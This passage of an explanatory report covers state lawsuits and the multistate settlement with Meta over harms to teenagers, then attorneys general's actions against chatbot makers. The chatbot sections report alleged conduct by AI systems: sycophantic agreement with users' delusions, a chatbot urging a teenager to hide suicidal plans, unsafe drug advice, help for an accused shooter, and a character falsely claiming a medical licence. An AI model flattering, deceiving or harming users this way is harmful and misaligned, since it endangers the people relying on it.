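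Meta said it would appeal the August ruling, and Torrez expected the appeal to take "months, if not years", according to Source NM. If Meta posts a bond, the five-year period stops running during an appeal, so Meta cannot wait out the period by appealing. But PBS noted that Meta has no deadline to introduce the changes.

### Los Angeles: a private negligence suit

The day after the New Mexico verdict, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in a case brought by a young woman under the initials K.G.M. She said she had become addicted to their apps as a child and that this had damaged her mental health. The jury awarded her $3 million in compensation and $3 million in punitive damages, with Meta responsible for 70 percent. TikTok and Snap had settled with her before the trial.

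Negligence means injuring someone by failing to take reasonable care. K.G.M. had to prove that the companies were careless, that she was harmed, and that their carelessness was a substantial factor in the harm. Meta blamed her problems on other things in her life, especially her family circumstances. The jury had to separate the effect of the apps from the effects of everything else that had happened to her.

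A state can avoid that problem by suing for deception. If Meta understated how often teenagers see bullying on Instagram, for example, the state can seek a penalty without proving that Instagram made any particular teenager depressed, because the penalty punishes the misleading statement rather than compensating a victim. K.G.M. sought compensation, so she had to prove that Meta and YouTube had harmed her.

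The amounts reflect this difference. K.G.M. won $6 million for one person's injuries, while New Mexico won at most $5,000 per violation. But the state could seek penalties for violations involving tens of thousands of teenagers in a single trial, and its total penalty was more than 60 times her award. Thousands of other private cases were still waiting for trial. Her verdict does not bind those juries, who must decide causation again for each plaintiff.

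Meta said it would appeal, as reported in Fox Business' *Meta vows appeal of 'landmark' social media verdicts*.

### Oakland: a trial without a verdict

The Oakland trial was supposed to test the multistate case. California, Colorado, Kentucky and New Jersey went first, and the other states in the federal case expected to go to trial later. Meta denied the allegations.

The states relied heavily on Meta's internal research and communications obtained in discovery, according to EPIC's *Meta Reaches $18 Billion Settlement with States over Youth Social Media Harms* (2026). Arturo Béjar, a former Meta engineering director, told the jury that the company had consistently put profits ahead of safety and cared most about how often and how long people used its apps. He added that Meta makes no money when people put the product down, according to *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in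 landmark trial* (Ortutay and Chan, 2026).

Instagram's Adam Mosseri began testifying on 25 August. The states' lawyers asked him about Take a Break, a feature that encourages teenagers to close the app. They accused him of promoting it in public when very few teenagers used it, Ruwitch reported. Mosseri defended Meta's record on child safety and privacy.

Take a Break is useful evidence for a deception claim because the states could compare what Mosseri said about the feature with data on how many people used it. They could do this without proving that Instagram was addictive. The feature is less useful as evidence that the design was unfair, since a reminder that few people use may be ineffective without being unfair.

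Meta settled the next day. Zuckerberg had not yet testified, and the jury never decided whether Meta had deceived anyone or whether COPPA applied to it.

Meta said in a court filing that penalties could reach $1.4 trillion, and news reports often gave that figure as the amount at stake. *Meta Pays $17,000,000,000 Over Harm to Kids on Social Media* (Kresak, 2026), for example, called the case a "$1.4 trillion lawsuit". The four states did not officially say how much they were seeking, and legal experts considered $1.4 trillion unlikely, if not impossible, according to Ortutay and Chan.

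Meta's $1.4 trillion figure relies on a very aggressive count of violations, presumably many for each user. Colorado's usual maximum is $20,000 per violation. Even if all four states could charge that much, reaching $1.4 trillion would require 70 million violations, and the four states have only about 59 million people. Counting each teenager once, which is closer to the New Mexico jury's approach, would give about $80 billion at the same $20,000, since the four states have roughly 4 million people aged 13 to 17.

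Meta also had a reason to calculate a high figure, since an absurdly large penalty is easier to challenge as unconstitutional. The $219.5 billion maximum in New Mexico's privacy case has a firmer basis, because a jury found the 43.9 million violations used to calculate it.

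## What did Meta agree to, and why do the reported sums differ?

Meta agreed to limit how long and when teenagers can use Facebook and Instagram, to check the age of every user in the participating states, and to pay those states about $12.2 billion over ten years. It owes them another $5 billion only if Snap, TikTok and YouTube accept similar limits and the most profitable of them pay as well. News outlets reported totals ranging from $16.7 billion to $18 billion, mostly because they counted different parts of the deal.

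The two sides negotiated for more than two years, according to PPC Land (2026). They signed the agreement on 25 August 2026, and Judge Gonzalez Rogers entered the consent judgment the next day, although ComplexDiscovery noted that the docket had initially allowed two weeks for responses. The agreement took effect on 27 August, and many of the product changes are due by late February 2027.

### Time limits

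By default, a teenager gets two hours a day on Facebook and Instagram combined. Both apps close from midnight to 6 a.m., apart from messages and settings. Meta must mute push notifications from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m. and, between mid-August and mid-June, from 8 a.m. to 3 p.m. on weekdays. It must interrupt teenagers with a pause after 60 minutes of use in a day and again after 90, and show them a notice after 15 minutes of continuous use. A teenager can choose a stricter daily limit but needs a supervising parent's approval for a looser one.

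The agreement closes some obvious loopholes in the two-hour limit. A teenager with two linked accounts gets two hours in total, and Meta has to look for unlinked accounts by comparing devices, phone numbers and email addresses. When the time runs out, Meta cannot suggest switching to its other app.

Messages do not count toward the two hours, and neither do videos of at least 22 minutes. PPC Land points out that the video exemption gives Meta a reason to steer teenagers toward longer videos. A 14-year-old who has spent two hours on Reels, Instagram's short videos, can still watch a 25-minute video, and then another. Compilations and padded videos count toward the limit, so Meta can't get around it by stringing Reels together. The states presumably thought long videos were less compulsive than an endless feed of short ones.

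The daily limit and the night block last five years, while most of Meta's other duties last ten. The five years start when Meta has introduced both limits or in late February 2027, whichever comes first. Unless Meta's rivals adopt similar limits, Meta's will lapse by early 2032, before a child who is six today turns 13.

Meta's limits last for the full ten years and become stricter if the rivals also adopt them. Teenagers would then get one hour a day on each app, and the night block would run from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m.

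### Likes, filters and feeds

Meta must hide like counts from teenagers, on their own posts and other people's, unless a supervising parent turns them back on. It must also stop teenagers from using filters that reshape a face in ways that would otherwise take cosmetic surgery or extreme makeup. Filters that turn someone into an elf or a puppy are still allowed.

Teenagers can choose a chronological feed that shows only posts from accounts they follow or have friended. Meta must offer this choice within ten days of identifying a new teenage account and every 90 days after that, without preselecting an answer. Teenagers can also switch off autoplay.

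Judge Gonzalez Rogers had excluded notifications, like counts, autoplay and recommendation algorithms from the states' unfairness claims. Meta has now agreed to change all four in some way, so the states got more by settling than they were likely to get from an unfairness verdict in her court.

The changes to autoplay and recommendations are much weaker than the others. The changes to notifications and like counts apply automatically, but a teenager who does nothing keeps autoplay and the personalized feed. Fairplay, a child advocacy group, told Gioino it was disappointed that Meta would not have to turn off by default the recommendation algorithms that connect children to predators and harmful material.

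### Age checks

The limits on teenagers are useful only if Meta knows which users are teenagers. Until now it has largely relied on the birthdate users enter when they sign up. By August 2027 it must assess the age of every Facebook and Instagram user in the participating states, for example by estimating it from a photo of their face. It can buy an age-checking method or build its own.

The agreement limits how often a method may mistake a teenager for an adult:

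| Method | Deadline | Ages 13 to 15 | Ages 16 and 17 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bought from another company | August 2027 | 3% | 10% |
| Built by Meta | August 2027 | 7% | 14% |
| Built by Meta | August 2028 | 5% | 10% |

Meta gets more time and looser limits for its own methods, but it has a legal reason to buy a certified outside method. If it uses one properly, the states must presume that it is complying.

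The percentages leave out teenagers who cheat, according to the text that EFF (2026) quotes. Gioino reports that children have fooled age-estimation software by drawing on facial hair, so a method could pass its annual test and still let through many more teenagers than the table suggests. To discourage cheating, Meta must limit users to three attempts per method in a day and six over two years. It must also recheck users who passed as adults but behave like teenagers.

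New users who have not had their age checked after 14 days get a teenager's account, whatever birthdate they gave. EFF thinks the same will probably happen to existing users who refuse a check, unless Meta can tell from other information that they are adults.

Meta must build a model to detect children under 13 and run it on every account within two years. Meta sets its own target for how many accounts to remove, and the auditor tells the states whether the target is reasonable.

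Meta must also presume that a user is under 13 if it investigates an account and finds no reliable sign of the user's age, unless there is good evidence that someone reported the account maliciously. Under that rule, uncertainty about the age of the 12-year-old in the states' complaint would have been a reason to close her four accounts rather than leave them up.

### The auditor and the ban on misleading safety claims

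An independent auditor, paid by Meta, will check whether the company is complying. Meta had to choose the auditor jointly with the State Committee, a bipartisan group of six attorney general's offices, by late October. The auditor can examine internal documents and data and question staff, although Meta can withhold legally privileged material. Meta can comment on a draft of each annual report, and the public gets a summary. If the final version identifies a serious gap, Meta must write a plan to fix it and get the auditor's approval.

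The auditor leaves after the fifth report, probably in 2032. Meta's ten-year duties run until August 2036, so for roughly the last four years the states will have to find violations themselves.

Only the participating governments can enforce the agreement. JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* explains that a parent whose child gets around the night block cannot sue Meta for violating the agreement. A state can go to court without delay if it believes a threat to public health or safety requires immediate action.

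Deception was the states' strongest claim, but the agreement does little to stop Meta from misleading the public in future. It bars Meta from making false or misleading statements about how well its safety features for teenagers work. This ban covers only statements made since the agreement took effect, and a state can enforce it only if a majority of the State Committee consents. Meta then gets 30 days' notice and a chance to propose a correction.

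The evidence from the Meta litigation shows how narrow the ban is. If Adam Mosseri again promoted Instagram's Take a Break feature while knowing that few teenagers used it, the ban would probably apply, because Take a Break is a safety feature. But if he again told reporters that Instagram's negative effect on teenagers was "quite small", he probably wouldn't break the agreement, because that statement is about the app as a whole. A state could presumably still sue over the statement under its consumer protection law, but it would have to start a new case.

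The independent audit also does not cover the ban. The most likely reason is that the auditor checks whether Meta has introduced the required features and how they perform, whereas a court has to decide whether a statement would mislead people. That is an inference, and Meta also had reasons to want the exclusion, for example because the auditor will see data on how well the pauses work and could easily compare it with what Meta tells the public. The states may be able to make some of those comparisons themselves from the auditor's reports.

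Meta also announced that it would set up an independent research foundation and share data with it from users who consent. PPC Land found no mention of a foundation in the signed agreement or the consent judgment, so the states could not use either document to make Meta create one.

### Why the reported sums differ

Exhibit B, a table attached to the settlement agreement, lists most of the money by state and territory. Meta pays in ten installments, each with $1.166 billion guaranteed and $502 million contingent for all the states together. The total is $11.66 billion guaranteed and $5.02 billion contingent, or $16.68 billion.

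Two payments are not in Exhibit B. Meta owes $459 million to settle older privacy complaints connected with Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that obtained data on millions of Facebook users. It also owes $75 million toward the states' investigation and legal costs. Different combinations of these amounts produce the figures in the news:

| Reported sum | What it seems to include | Calculation |
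|---|---|---|
| $16.7 billion | Exhibit B only | $11.66 billion + $5.02 billion = $16.68 billion |
| $17.1 billion | Exhibit B and the Cambridge Analytica payment | $16.68 billion + $0.46 billion = $17.14 billion |
| $17.2 billion | The same, plus legal costs | $17.14 billion + $0.075 billion = $17.21 billion |
| $12.1 billion or $12.2 billion | The guaranteed money, without or with legal costs | $12.12 billion or $12.19 billion |
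| $18 billion | The multistate deal and the Texas deal | $17.1 billion + more than $1 billion |

New Jersey announced a maximum of $17.1 billion and a minimum of $12.1 billion. Judging by the amounts, the state probably left the $75 million for legal costs out of both figures.

Colorado, New Jersey and Kentucky cannot be getting the full $16.7 billion that one news outlet tied to them. Under Exhibit B, New Jersey can receive at most $752 million, and California, which gets the most of any state, can receive at most $2.2 billion.

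The figure is almost certainly the total for all the states without the Cambridge Analytica money. Subtracting $459 million from $17.14 billion gives $16.68 billion, the total in Exhibit B. *Meta settles 29-state youth case for up to $16.68bn* (Stanciuc, 2026) gives the same maximum, taken from the court papers. The Washington Examiner's *Meta lost $16.7 billion. You just lost your digital privacy* also used the figure for a settlement with almost every attorney general. The outlet may have named those three states because they were trying the case alongside California, though this is an inference.

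The $18 billion includes Texas, which announced its own settlement of more than $1 billion on the same day. AEI's *Meta’s Multistate Settlement over Alleged Harm to Minors and Deception* (2026) also gives a combined total of about $18 billion for the two deals. Meta divides this total into about $12.7 billion guaranteed and $5.3 billion contingent. Meta's numbers leave a little under $1 billion for Texas, less than the amount Texas announced, but rounding may explain the gap.

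Texas does not seem to have gained much money by settling separately. If its deal is worth slightly more than $1 billion, it will receive a little over $30 per resident, while California is guaranteed about $39 and could receive $56. Texas apparently got the same block from midnight to 6 a.m., and it is on the list of states that may still join the multistate agreement.

Payments spread over many years are worth less than the same amount paid today. At a 5 percent discount rate, the guaranteed $12.2 billion is worth about $10 billion now. That may be why Meta told investors to expect a legal expense of about $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026.

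### What must happen before Meta owes the contingent money

About 30 percent of each state's share depends on what Snap, TikTok and YouTube do. Before Meta owes a state this money, five things must happen:

1. **All three rivals adopt the time limits.** Each must have a daily limit and a night block equivalent to Meta's. It can agree to them in a binding deal with the state, or a state or federal law can impose them. It can also adopt them voluntarily if an independent auditor certifies that it has done so.
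2. **They check ages.** Each must be under a duty to identify users aged 13 to 17 that is at least as strict as Meta's.
3. **They accept audits.** An independent auditor must review each company's time limits and age checks for at least five years.
4. **The most profitable rivals pay.** Any of the three with annual profits above $10 billion must owe the state at least as much as Meta's contingent payments to it. The rivals can also meet this condition across a group of states.
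5. **They do all this in time.** If a state has not met the conditions when the agreement ends in August 2036, Meta keeps that state's contingent money.

New Jersey's contingent share, for example, is about $227 million. Meta would presumably have to pay it only if YouTube owed New Jersey at least that much. Snap, a much smaller company, presumably wouldn't have to pay anything, but it would still have to adopt the limits.

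A company drops off the list of rivals if its service is no longer available to American teenagers. A new social media company joins if at least 5 million American teenagers use its product every month and spend an average of at least 30 minutes a day on it. AI chatbots do not count.

Platformer and New Hampshire's announcement of the settlement, which the City of Rochester, New Hampshire published, both include Snap along with TikTok and YouTube. Some other accounts mention only TikTok and YouTube, and Meta addressed its open letter about the limits to those two alone. Snap's inclusion matters because any one of the three, even the smallest, can block the $5 billion payment to the states by refusing to adopt the limits, unless a law forces it to.

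The first three steps are enough to tighten Meta's own limits, even if no rival pays the states. If Congress required every large platform to limit teenagers' time, check their ages and submit to audits, Instagram's limit could fall to an hour a day without Meta owing the contingent money.

The states also agreed not to treat Meta's rivals more gently. If a state settles with TikTok on easier terms for time limits, age checks or audits, it must loosen Meta's terms to match. If Meta agrees to stricter time limits with another state by August 2028, the participating states get them too. If Meta pays another state more per person in a settlement before trial, it must pay the participating states the difference, up to the total of the contingent payments.

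This last promise probably makes it harder for Florida, which did not join, to get a better offer. The participating states and territories have more than 280 million residents, so each extra dollar per Floridian would cost Meta about $23 million in Florida and more than $280 million elsewhere. The promise covers only pretrial settlements, so Florida could avoid the problem by going to trial.

### Legal limits

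Meta admitted no wrongdoing. The agreement does not set a standard of care, the level of caution that the law would expect of other companies. The two sides also declared that it is not a precedent in states that did not join or in other countries.

The parties intended to keep the agreement from being used as evidence in other cases, except where a court needs it to approve, interpret or enforce the deal. They relied on Rule 408 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, which generally stops a party from using a settlement to prove that a disputed claim is valid. The rule exists because companies would settle less often if settling counted as an admission of liability. It has exceptions, such as using a settlement to show that a witness is biased, and state courts apply their own rules of evidence, so a judge in another case would decide what to admit.

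The participating states gave up their claims over the conduct they had alleged, including claims they do not yet know about. They kept the right to bring criminal, tax, environmental and most antitrust cases. They also kept claims from investigations listed in a letter that Colorado's attorney general sent to Meta on 25 August. The agreement mentions the letter but does not include it, so its readers cannot tell what those investigations concern.

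Families can still sue over injuries to their children, and school districts, cities and tribes can continue the suits they have already filed. ABC News' *A look at major lawsuits against Meta and other social media companies* (2026) reports that Meta still faces litigation elsewhere over young people's mental health. The settlement ended the states' case, but Meta must pay separately for any private suits it loses or settles.

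### Is the deal too weak?

Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, called the settlement a "weak payoff attempt" (Eastman, 2026, *Meta Agrees to $17.1 Billion Multistate Settlement*). The sum is small for Meta, which took in $59.36 billion from advertising in the second quarter of 2026. At that rate, it takes in each year's guaranteed payment in less than two days. Julie Scelfo, the founder of Mothers Against Media Addiction, told Gioino that the amount was inadequate compared with the tobacco settlement. Cigarette makers agreed to pay an average of about $8 billion a year over the first 25 years, before adjusting for inflation, while Meta will pay the states at most about $1.7 billion a year.

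The states that settled see it very differently. Connecticut's attorney general, William Tong, said Meta had "essentially surrendered", according to MLex (2026). The Colorado Attorney General's *Attorney General Weiser announces historic settlement with Meta Platforms* (2026) emphasizes the "sweeping child-safety reforms" as well as the money.

Uthmeier has a point about the payment, since a company can easily afford to pay two days' revenue a year. But the time limits could cost Meta more than the payments, because it earns money from the time people spend on its apps. By settling, the states also avoided the risk that a jury would award them nothing, and the years of appeals that would have followed a win.

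New Mexico's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, called the settlement "real progress", but he had hoped it would include the protections his own state won in court, such as its chatbot ban and its stronger safeguards against adults who target children in private messages.

The New Mexico order is stronger on messages because it blocks unconnected adults outright, whereas the national settlement relies mainly on telling parents. Under the settlement, Meta must notify a supervising parent when a teenager first communicates directly with an adult, and warn the parent about contact with accounts Meta suspects of sexual blackmail. Neither notice helps a teenager whose parents don't use the supervision tools.

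The settling states can reply that their deal sets a stricter time limit than New Mexico's, which works out to about three hours a day. The changes their deal requires should also come sooner, since the California Attorney General stressed that Meta must make them "within months", whereas Meta has said it will appeal the New Mexico ruling.

### Does it go too far?

EFF thinks the settlement is a bad deal for everyone who uses Facebook or Instagram. It mainly objects that Meta must check adults' ages to find teenagers, which threatens privacy and anonymity. Adults get no new privacy protections in return.

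EFF also notes that the agreement limits how often Meta may mistake teenagers for adults but not how often it may mistake adults for teenagers. Meta could therefore meet its targets easily by classifying more adults as teenagers. If face-scanning software treated everyone who looked younger than 25 as a teenager, it would miss very few teenagers, but it would also put many 20-year-olds under a two-hour limit.

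The agreement partly addresses both objections. Meta must delete data collected solely to check ages once it no longer needs the data, and adults who end up with teenage accounts can appeal. EFF replies that Meta only has to delete the data within a "reasonable" period, which the agreement does not define. The appeals process also helps only adults who use it. A limit on errors in both directions would have been better, and the states could have asked for one.

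EFF is also concerned about what parents can see. A supervising parent gets the usernames of a teenager's connections and of everyone who messages the teenager. Parents also learn when their child repeatedly searches for terms related to suicide or eating disorders. Meta describes the settlement as part of its efforts "to empower parents and support teens". Some parents could use the search notice to get help for a child in danger, but a teenager who is afraid of their parents may stop searching for help. Fairplay complained that the deal gives parents too many tools and restricts too few harmful features.

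EFF also worries about political pressure on what teenagers can read. The agreement requires Meta to keep limiting teenagers' exposure to certain kinds of content, and states can enforce that duty. EFF says Meta has used its rules on restricted goods to justify removing information about abortion medication. An attorney general who opposes abortion could threaten legal action unless Meta hid more of this information from teenagers.

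Meta and the states can answer that these are Meta's own rules, which Instagram already applies. The agreement does not let a state write new ones. But Meta will find it harder to relax the rules or interpret them leniently when any of 51 attorneys general might object.

In *Unpacking Meta's Massive Settlement with State Attorneys General* (2026), Clay Calvert, a legal scholar at the American Enterprise Institute, argues that the contingent money puts pressure on Meta's competitors TikTok and Google, which owns YouTube. They can each pay about $5.3 billion and change their products, or risk a lawsuit from the states. He notes that some critics call this "regulatory capture via litigation", meaning that Meta is using the states to impose costs on its rivals.

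Meta's chief legal officer, C.J. Mahoney, gave a different reason for including the other companies. He said teenagers "move fluidly across dozens of apps", so the rules have to cover the whole industry. Meta benefits if its rivals face the same limits, but Mahoney is also right about how teenagers behave. A 15-year-old who runs out of time on Instagram can open TikTok a few seconds later. If TikTok never adopts a limit, the settlement may reduce teenagers' time on Meta's apps much more than their total time on social media.

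Calvert also lists the criticism that some of these changes would violate the First Amendment if a statute required them. Meta can give up its own constitutional objections in a settlement, as companies often do, but teenagers have their own free speech rights and did not sign the agreement.

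## How did attorneys general turn from social media to chatbots?

Attorneys general started with Meta, which they were already suing. In May 2025, with the multistate case more than a year from trial, a group of them raised concerns about the company's chatbot, Meta AI. By the end of September 2026, Kentucky had sued the maker of Character.AI, Florida had sued OpenAI, and 42 states were investigating OpenAI together. The attorneys general reused the coalitions, tactics and consumer protection laws from the social media cases. The accusations changed more, because the states now objected to a product's responses to users as well as how long it kept them using it.

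### The letters of 2025

In the first letter, Nebraska's attorney general joined 28 attorneys general in expressing concern that Meta AI was exposing children to explicit content, according to the Nebraska Attorney General's *AG Hilgers Joins 28 Attorneys General Expressing Concerns over Meta AI* (2025).

In August, a much larger group of attorneys general wrote to twelve companies, including Meta, OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and several makers of companion chatbots, which act as a friend or romantic partner. The letter followed the release of internal documents showing that Meta's rules let its chatbots "flirt and engage in romantic roleplay with children", including eight-year-olds. It also cited cases in which other companies' chatbots had allegedly encouraged teenagers toward suicide and murder. The attorneys general demanded policies that would stop chatbots from sexualizing children,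 according to the Iowa Attorney General's *Attorney General Brenna Bird Demands Companies End Predatory AI Interactions with Kids* (2025). The letter ended with the warning "if you knowingly harm kids, you will answer for it", as quoted by the Louisiana Attorney General.

Tennessee, Illinois, North Carolina and South Carolina led the 44 signatories. The signatories came from American Samoa, the Northern Mariana Islands and every state except Alabama, Kansas, Maryland, Michigan, Montana, Oregon, Texas and Wisconsin. They included six of the eight states that later sued OpenAI.

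As in the social media cases, the states were using Meta's own documents against it. Meta's Instagram research had shown that the company knew about harm. Its chatbot rules were in one way more damaging, because they showed that it had approved the conduct in advance. But the rules were evidence against only one of the twelve companies.

In their December letter, the attorneys general warned of "sycophantic and delusional" output, Source NM reported, a problem that social media does not have in the same form. Sycophancy is a chatbot's tendency to agree with and flatter its user, even when the user is wrong or at risk. A sycophantic chatbot might tell someone who believes the neighbors are spying on them that the suspicion is reasonable.

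Pennsylvania, New Jersey, Massachusetts and West Virginia led the letter, which went to the same twelve companies and to Character Technologies, the maker of Character.AI. The attorneys general wanted robust safety testing, recall procedures and clear warnings to consumers, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General. They asked the companies to commit to changes by 16 January 2026 and to arrange meetings with Pennsylvania and New Jersey.

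This time 42 attorneys general signed, from 38 states, the District of Columbia, American Samoa, Puerto Rico and the US Virgin Islands. California and Texas did not sign, and neither did Arizona, Kansas or Nebraska, three of the eight states that later sued OpenAI.

Iowa's attorney general, Brenna Bird, said the companies "lure children into addiction to their platforms". The states had said much the same about Instagram. But nothing in the Meta settlement resembles the demand for recall procedures, which is more typical of cars and toys. The demand makes some sense for chatbots, since a company can withdraw a faulty model and restore an earlier one.

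The letters could also help the states in court when a consumer protection law requires proof of what a company knew. A company warned by 42 attorneys general will have trouble arguing that it had no reason to look into the risk. The letters do not prove that any statement about safety was false.

### The suits against Character.AI

Kentucky's attorney general, Russell Coleman, sued Character Technologies and its founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, on 8 January 2026, eight days before the December letter's deadline. It was the first state lawsuit over harm from a chatbot, according to Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Hit With First State Kids’ Chatbot Harm Suit* (2026). Character.AI lets people create their own chatbot characters and has more than 20 million monthly users.

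Kentucky relies on its consumer protection and data protection statutes and on product liability law. It calls Character.AI a defective product that exploits "the developmental vulnerabilities of children", according to Law360's *Kentucky AG's lawsuit over chatbot safety (US)*. It also alleges that the company trained its AI model on children's data without disclosing it. The state wants at least $2,000 per violation, according to LegalReader. It also seeks an order barring the company from deploying the technology the state calls dangerous, according to The Record's *Kentucky sues Character.AI, alleging it harms children and violates data law*.

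Coleman had experience with this kind of case because Kentucky was already suing TikTok under the same consumer protection act. Kentucky later became one of the four states that took Meta to trial in Oakland. In the TikTok case, it alleges that features such as infinite scroll and autoplay exploit young people's vulnerabilities, and that TikTok misled parents about how well its safety tools work. A state judge refused to dismiss those claims, according to State AG Report's *TikTok Can't Scroll Past Kentucky's Lawsuit*.

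The Character.AI suit makes a similar argument about a different vulnerability. Coleman says the chatbot preys on children's inability to tell real friends from artificial ones, according to Route Fifty's *Kentucky attorney general's lawsuit says AI company 'preys' on youth* (2026). No court appears to have ruled on that argument yet. The TikTok decision is encouraging for Kentucky, but it concerned an app that distributes other people's videos, so it does not settle how the law treats a chatbot that writes its own messages.

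Character.AI replied that it had already stopped users under 18 in the United States from having open-ended chats with its characters. Meta never restricted teenagers on Instagram that much. Character.AI's change may make an injunction seem less urgent, but it would not protect the company from penalties for what it did earlier.

Governor Josh Shapiro's administration, rather than Pennsylvania's attorney general, sued Character Technologies in May. A state investigator had posed as a patient with depression, and a character called Emilie allegedly claimed to be licensed to practice psychiatry in Pennsylvania and the United Kingdom, according to Insurance Journal's *Pennsylvania Sues Character AI, Says Chatbot Poses as Doctors* (2026). WHYY's *Pennsylvania sues AI company* reported that the state accuses the company of the unlawful practice of medicine. Character.AI says it adds clear disclaimers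 telling users not to rely on its characters for professional advice.

New Mexico had used a similar undercover method against Meta, with investigators who posed as children. It compared what they found with what Meta's executives had told the public. In Pennsylvania's case, however, the alleged deception came from the chatbot itself. The state has the conversation, so the false statement is easy to prove but harder to attribute to the company. Character.AI's users create characters, so the company may argue that someone else supplied the false credentials.

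### Florida sues OpenAI

Florida's suit followed a mass shooting at Florida State University in April 2025, in which a gunman killed two people and injured six. State prosecutors later reviewed conversations between ChatGPT and Phoenix Ikner, the student accused of the attack, and opened a criminal investigation, according to the Florida Attorney General's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*. Uthmeier had announced his own investigation of OpenAI on 9 April 2026, as PPC Land noted. On 1 June he filed a civil suit against the company and its chief executive, Sam Altman.

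Uthmeier later refused to join the Meta settlement, so Florida has stayed outside the main coalition on social media, though it moved first on OpenAI. Lawyers from a private firm, Keller Postman, signed the complaint alongside the state's own lawyers.

The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) has ten counts, and most of them have a counterpart in the social media litigation:

| Count | What Florida alleges | Closest social media claim |
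|---|---|---|
| 1. Unfair practices | OpenAI offered a dangerous product without adequate testing or age checks, and with features that encourage compulsive use | The states' unfairness claims against Meta |
| 2. Unconscionable practices | Users, including children, must accept terms that do not let them understand how ChatGPT works | The second count in New Mexico's jury trial |
| 3. Deceptive practices | OpenAI misled people about ChatGPT's safety, reliability and testing | The states' deception claims against Meta |
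| 4. Unfair collection of children's data | OpenAI collects data from children under 13 without their parents' consent | The states' COPPA claim against Meta |
| 5. Negligence | OpenAI failed to design, test and market ChatGPT with reasonable care | K.G.M.'s private suit in Los Angeles |
| 6. Gross negligence | OpenAI and Altman consciously disregarded a serious danger | K.G.M.'s suit, with a higher degree of fault |
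| 7. Strict liability for design | ChatGPT is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect | The families' product liability claims |
| 8. Strict liability for failure to warn | OpenAI did not warn of self-harm, violence, addiction or cognitive decline | The failure-to-warn claims against Meta |
| 9. Fraudulent misrepresentation | OpenAI falsely said ChatGPT was safe for teenagers, and consumers relied on it | The deception claims, with reliance added |
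| 10. Public nuisance | ChatGPT endangers health and safety throughout Florida | New Mexico's nuisance claim against Meta |

Altman is a defendant on every count except the ninth. The first four counts rest on Florida's consumer protection statute. Most of the others require Florida to show that ChatGPT caused harm, so they will probably be harder to win.

### Florida's evidence of deception

Some of the statements Florida challenges are vague. Altman promoted GPT-5, one of the models behind ChatGPT, as a "team of Ph.D. level experts in your pocket", which OpenAI can call puffery. OpenAI's claim that "ChatGPT helps keep teens safe by default" is a better target because it is specific enough for Florida to compare with how ChatGPT treats teenagers under its default settings.

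Florida had much less inside information about OpenAI than the states had about Meta. The states had investigated Instagram for about two years before they sued, and they could quote Meta's own surveys. Florida sued less than eight weeks after announcing its investigation, and much of its account of OpenAI comes from news articles and private plaintiffs' complaints. Apart from the defendants' public statements, Florida makes its allegations on "information and belief", a phrase plaintiffs use for things they have reason to believe but do not know firsthand. If the case reaches discovery, Florida can demand the documents it lacks.

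The most coherent part of the complaint is about one model, GPT-4o. Florida alleges that OpenAI moved the launch forward to May 2024 to get ahead of Google and cut safety testing from months to one week. Altman allegedly overruled safety staff who wanted more time. Florida says several people in the incidents it describes used this model, including Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide. It also notes that OpenAI later admitted GPT-4o's responses were "overly supportive but disingenuous".

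This is the kind of contrast that helped the states against Meta, since OpenAI was telling the public that safety was central to its mission. But the admission came in April 2025, almost a year after the launch, so Florida would still need to show that longer testing in 2024 would have revealed the problem. Florida also says OpenAI designed the model to be sycophantic to keep people talking. Meta's engineers chose to build infinite scroll, but a model can become sycophantic in training without anyone intending it, so internal documents about OpenAI's intentions could be important.

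Much of the complaint's material about Altman is less useful. It includes disputes at his first company, Loopt, including one over how many daily users it had when he sold it in 2012. Even if true, these claims reveal little about whether OpenAI misled Floridians about ChatGPT. The allegation that he personally overruled the safety staff is far more relevant, both to his liability and to the claim of gross negligence.

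### The incidents in the complaint

The suits against Meta were mainly about children and teenagers. Florida's complaint also covers adults who harmed themselves, lost touch with reality or attacked other people:

- Adam Raine wanted someone to find a sign of his plans and stop him. ChatGPT allegedly told him to keep it hidden.
- Sam Nelson, a young man from Texas, died after ChatGPT allegedly told him that it was safe to combine two drugs.
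- Ikner allegedly asked ChatGPT how many deaths would make a shooting national news and when the student union was busiest, and it answered him.
- The man accused of killing two University of South Florida graduate students in 2026 allegedly got advice from ChatGPT on disposing of bodies.
- Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother and himself after ChatGPT allegedly endorsed his suspicion that she was poisoning him.
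- Allan Brooks spent weeks believing that he had made a mathematical breakthrough. A former OpenAI researcher found that ChatGPT had agreed with him in 86 percent of its messages and flattered him in 91 percent.

The complaint also describes less dramatic failures, such as invented court cases that lawyers cited in their filings and bad advice about taxes.

Although Brooks's story is one of the less violent examples, it may fit a consumer protection case best. ChatGPT allegedly told him that he needed a paid subscription to develop his theory, and he bought one immediately. Florida can describe that as a sale resulting from a false statement. In the shootings, OpenAI can argue that the killer's own decision caused the deaths. Florida does not have to overcome that argument to prove deception, but it will come up in the negligence and product liability claims.

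The shootings also differ from the harms in the Meta cases because the victims may never have used the product. For its unfairness claim, Florida argues that neither users nor bystanders could have avoided the injuries, because OpenAI did not warn them of the danger.

### The money Florida could win

Florida is seeking penalties of up to $10,000 for each willful violation, twice New Mexico's maximum. A violation is willful if the company knew or should have known that its conduct was unfair or deceptive. The state says ChatGPT has millions of users in Florida, including tens of thousands of children under 13. If a court counted one violation per user, the maximum penalty would be $200 million for 20,000 of those children and $10 billion for a million users.

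Florida is also asking for restitution, disgorgement, damages and punitive damages. Restitution could matter more than it did against Meta, because some people pay for ChatGPT. Florida argues that people who use the free version give their data in exchange for the service. Judge Gonzalez Rogers accepted a similar argument when Meta claimed that consumer protection laws did not apply to its free apps.

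### The fight over which court hears the case

Florida wanted to litigate in its own courts, which cannot hear a COPPA claim. So it alleged that collecting children's data in violation of COPPA was an unfair practice under Florida law, and expressly disclaimed any federal claim.

OpenAI moved the case to federal court, arguing that the references to COPPA raised a question of federal law. Florida replied that COPPA was only one of several theories behind its consumer protection claims and asked the court to send the case back to state court, according to WQCS's *OpenAI lawsuit lands in Fort Pierce federal court before Judge Aileen Cannon* (2026).

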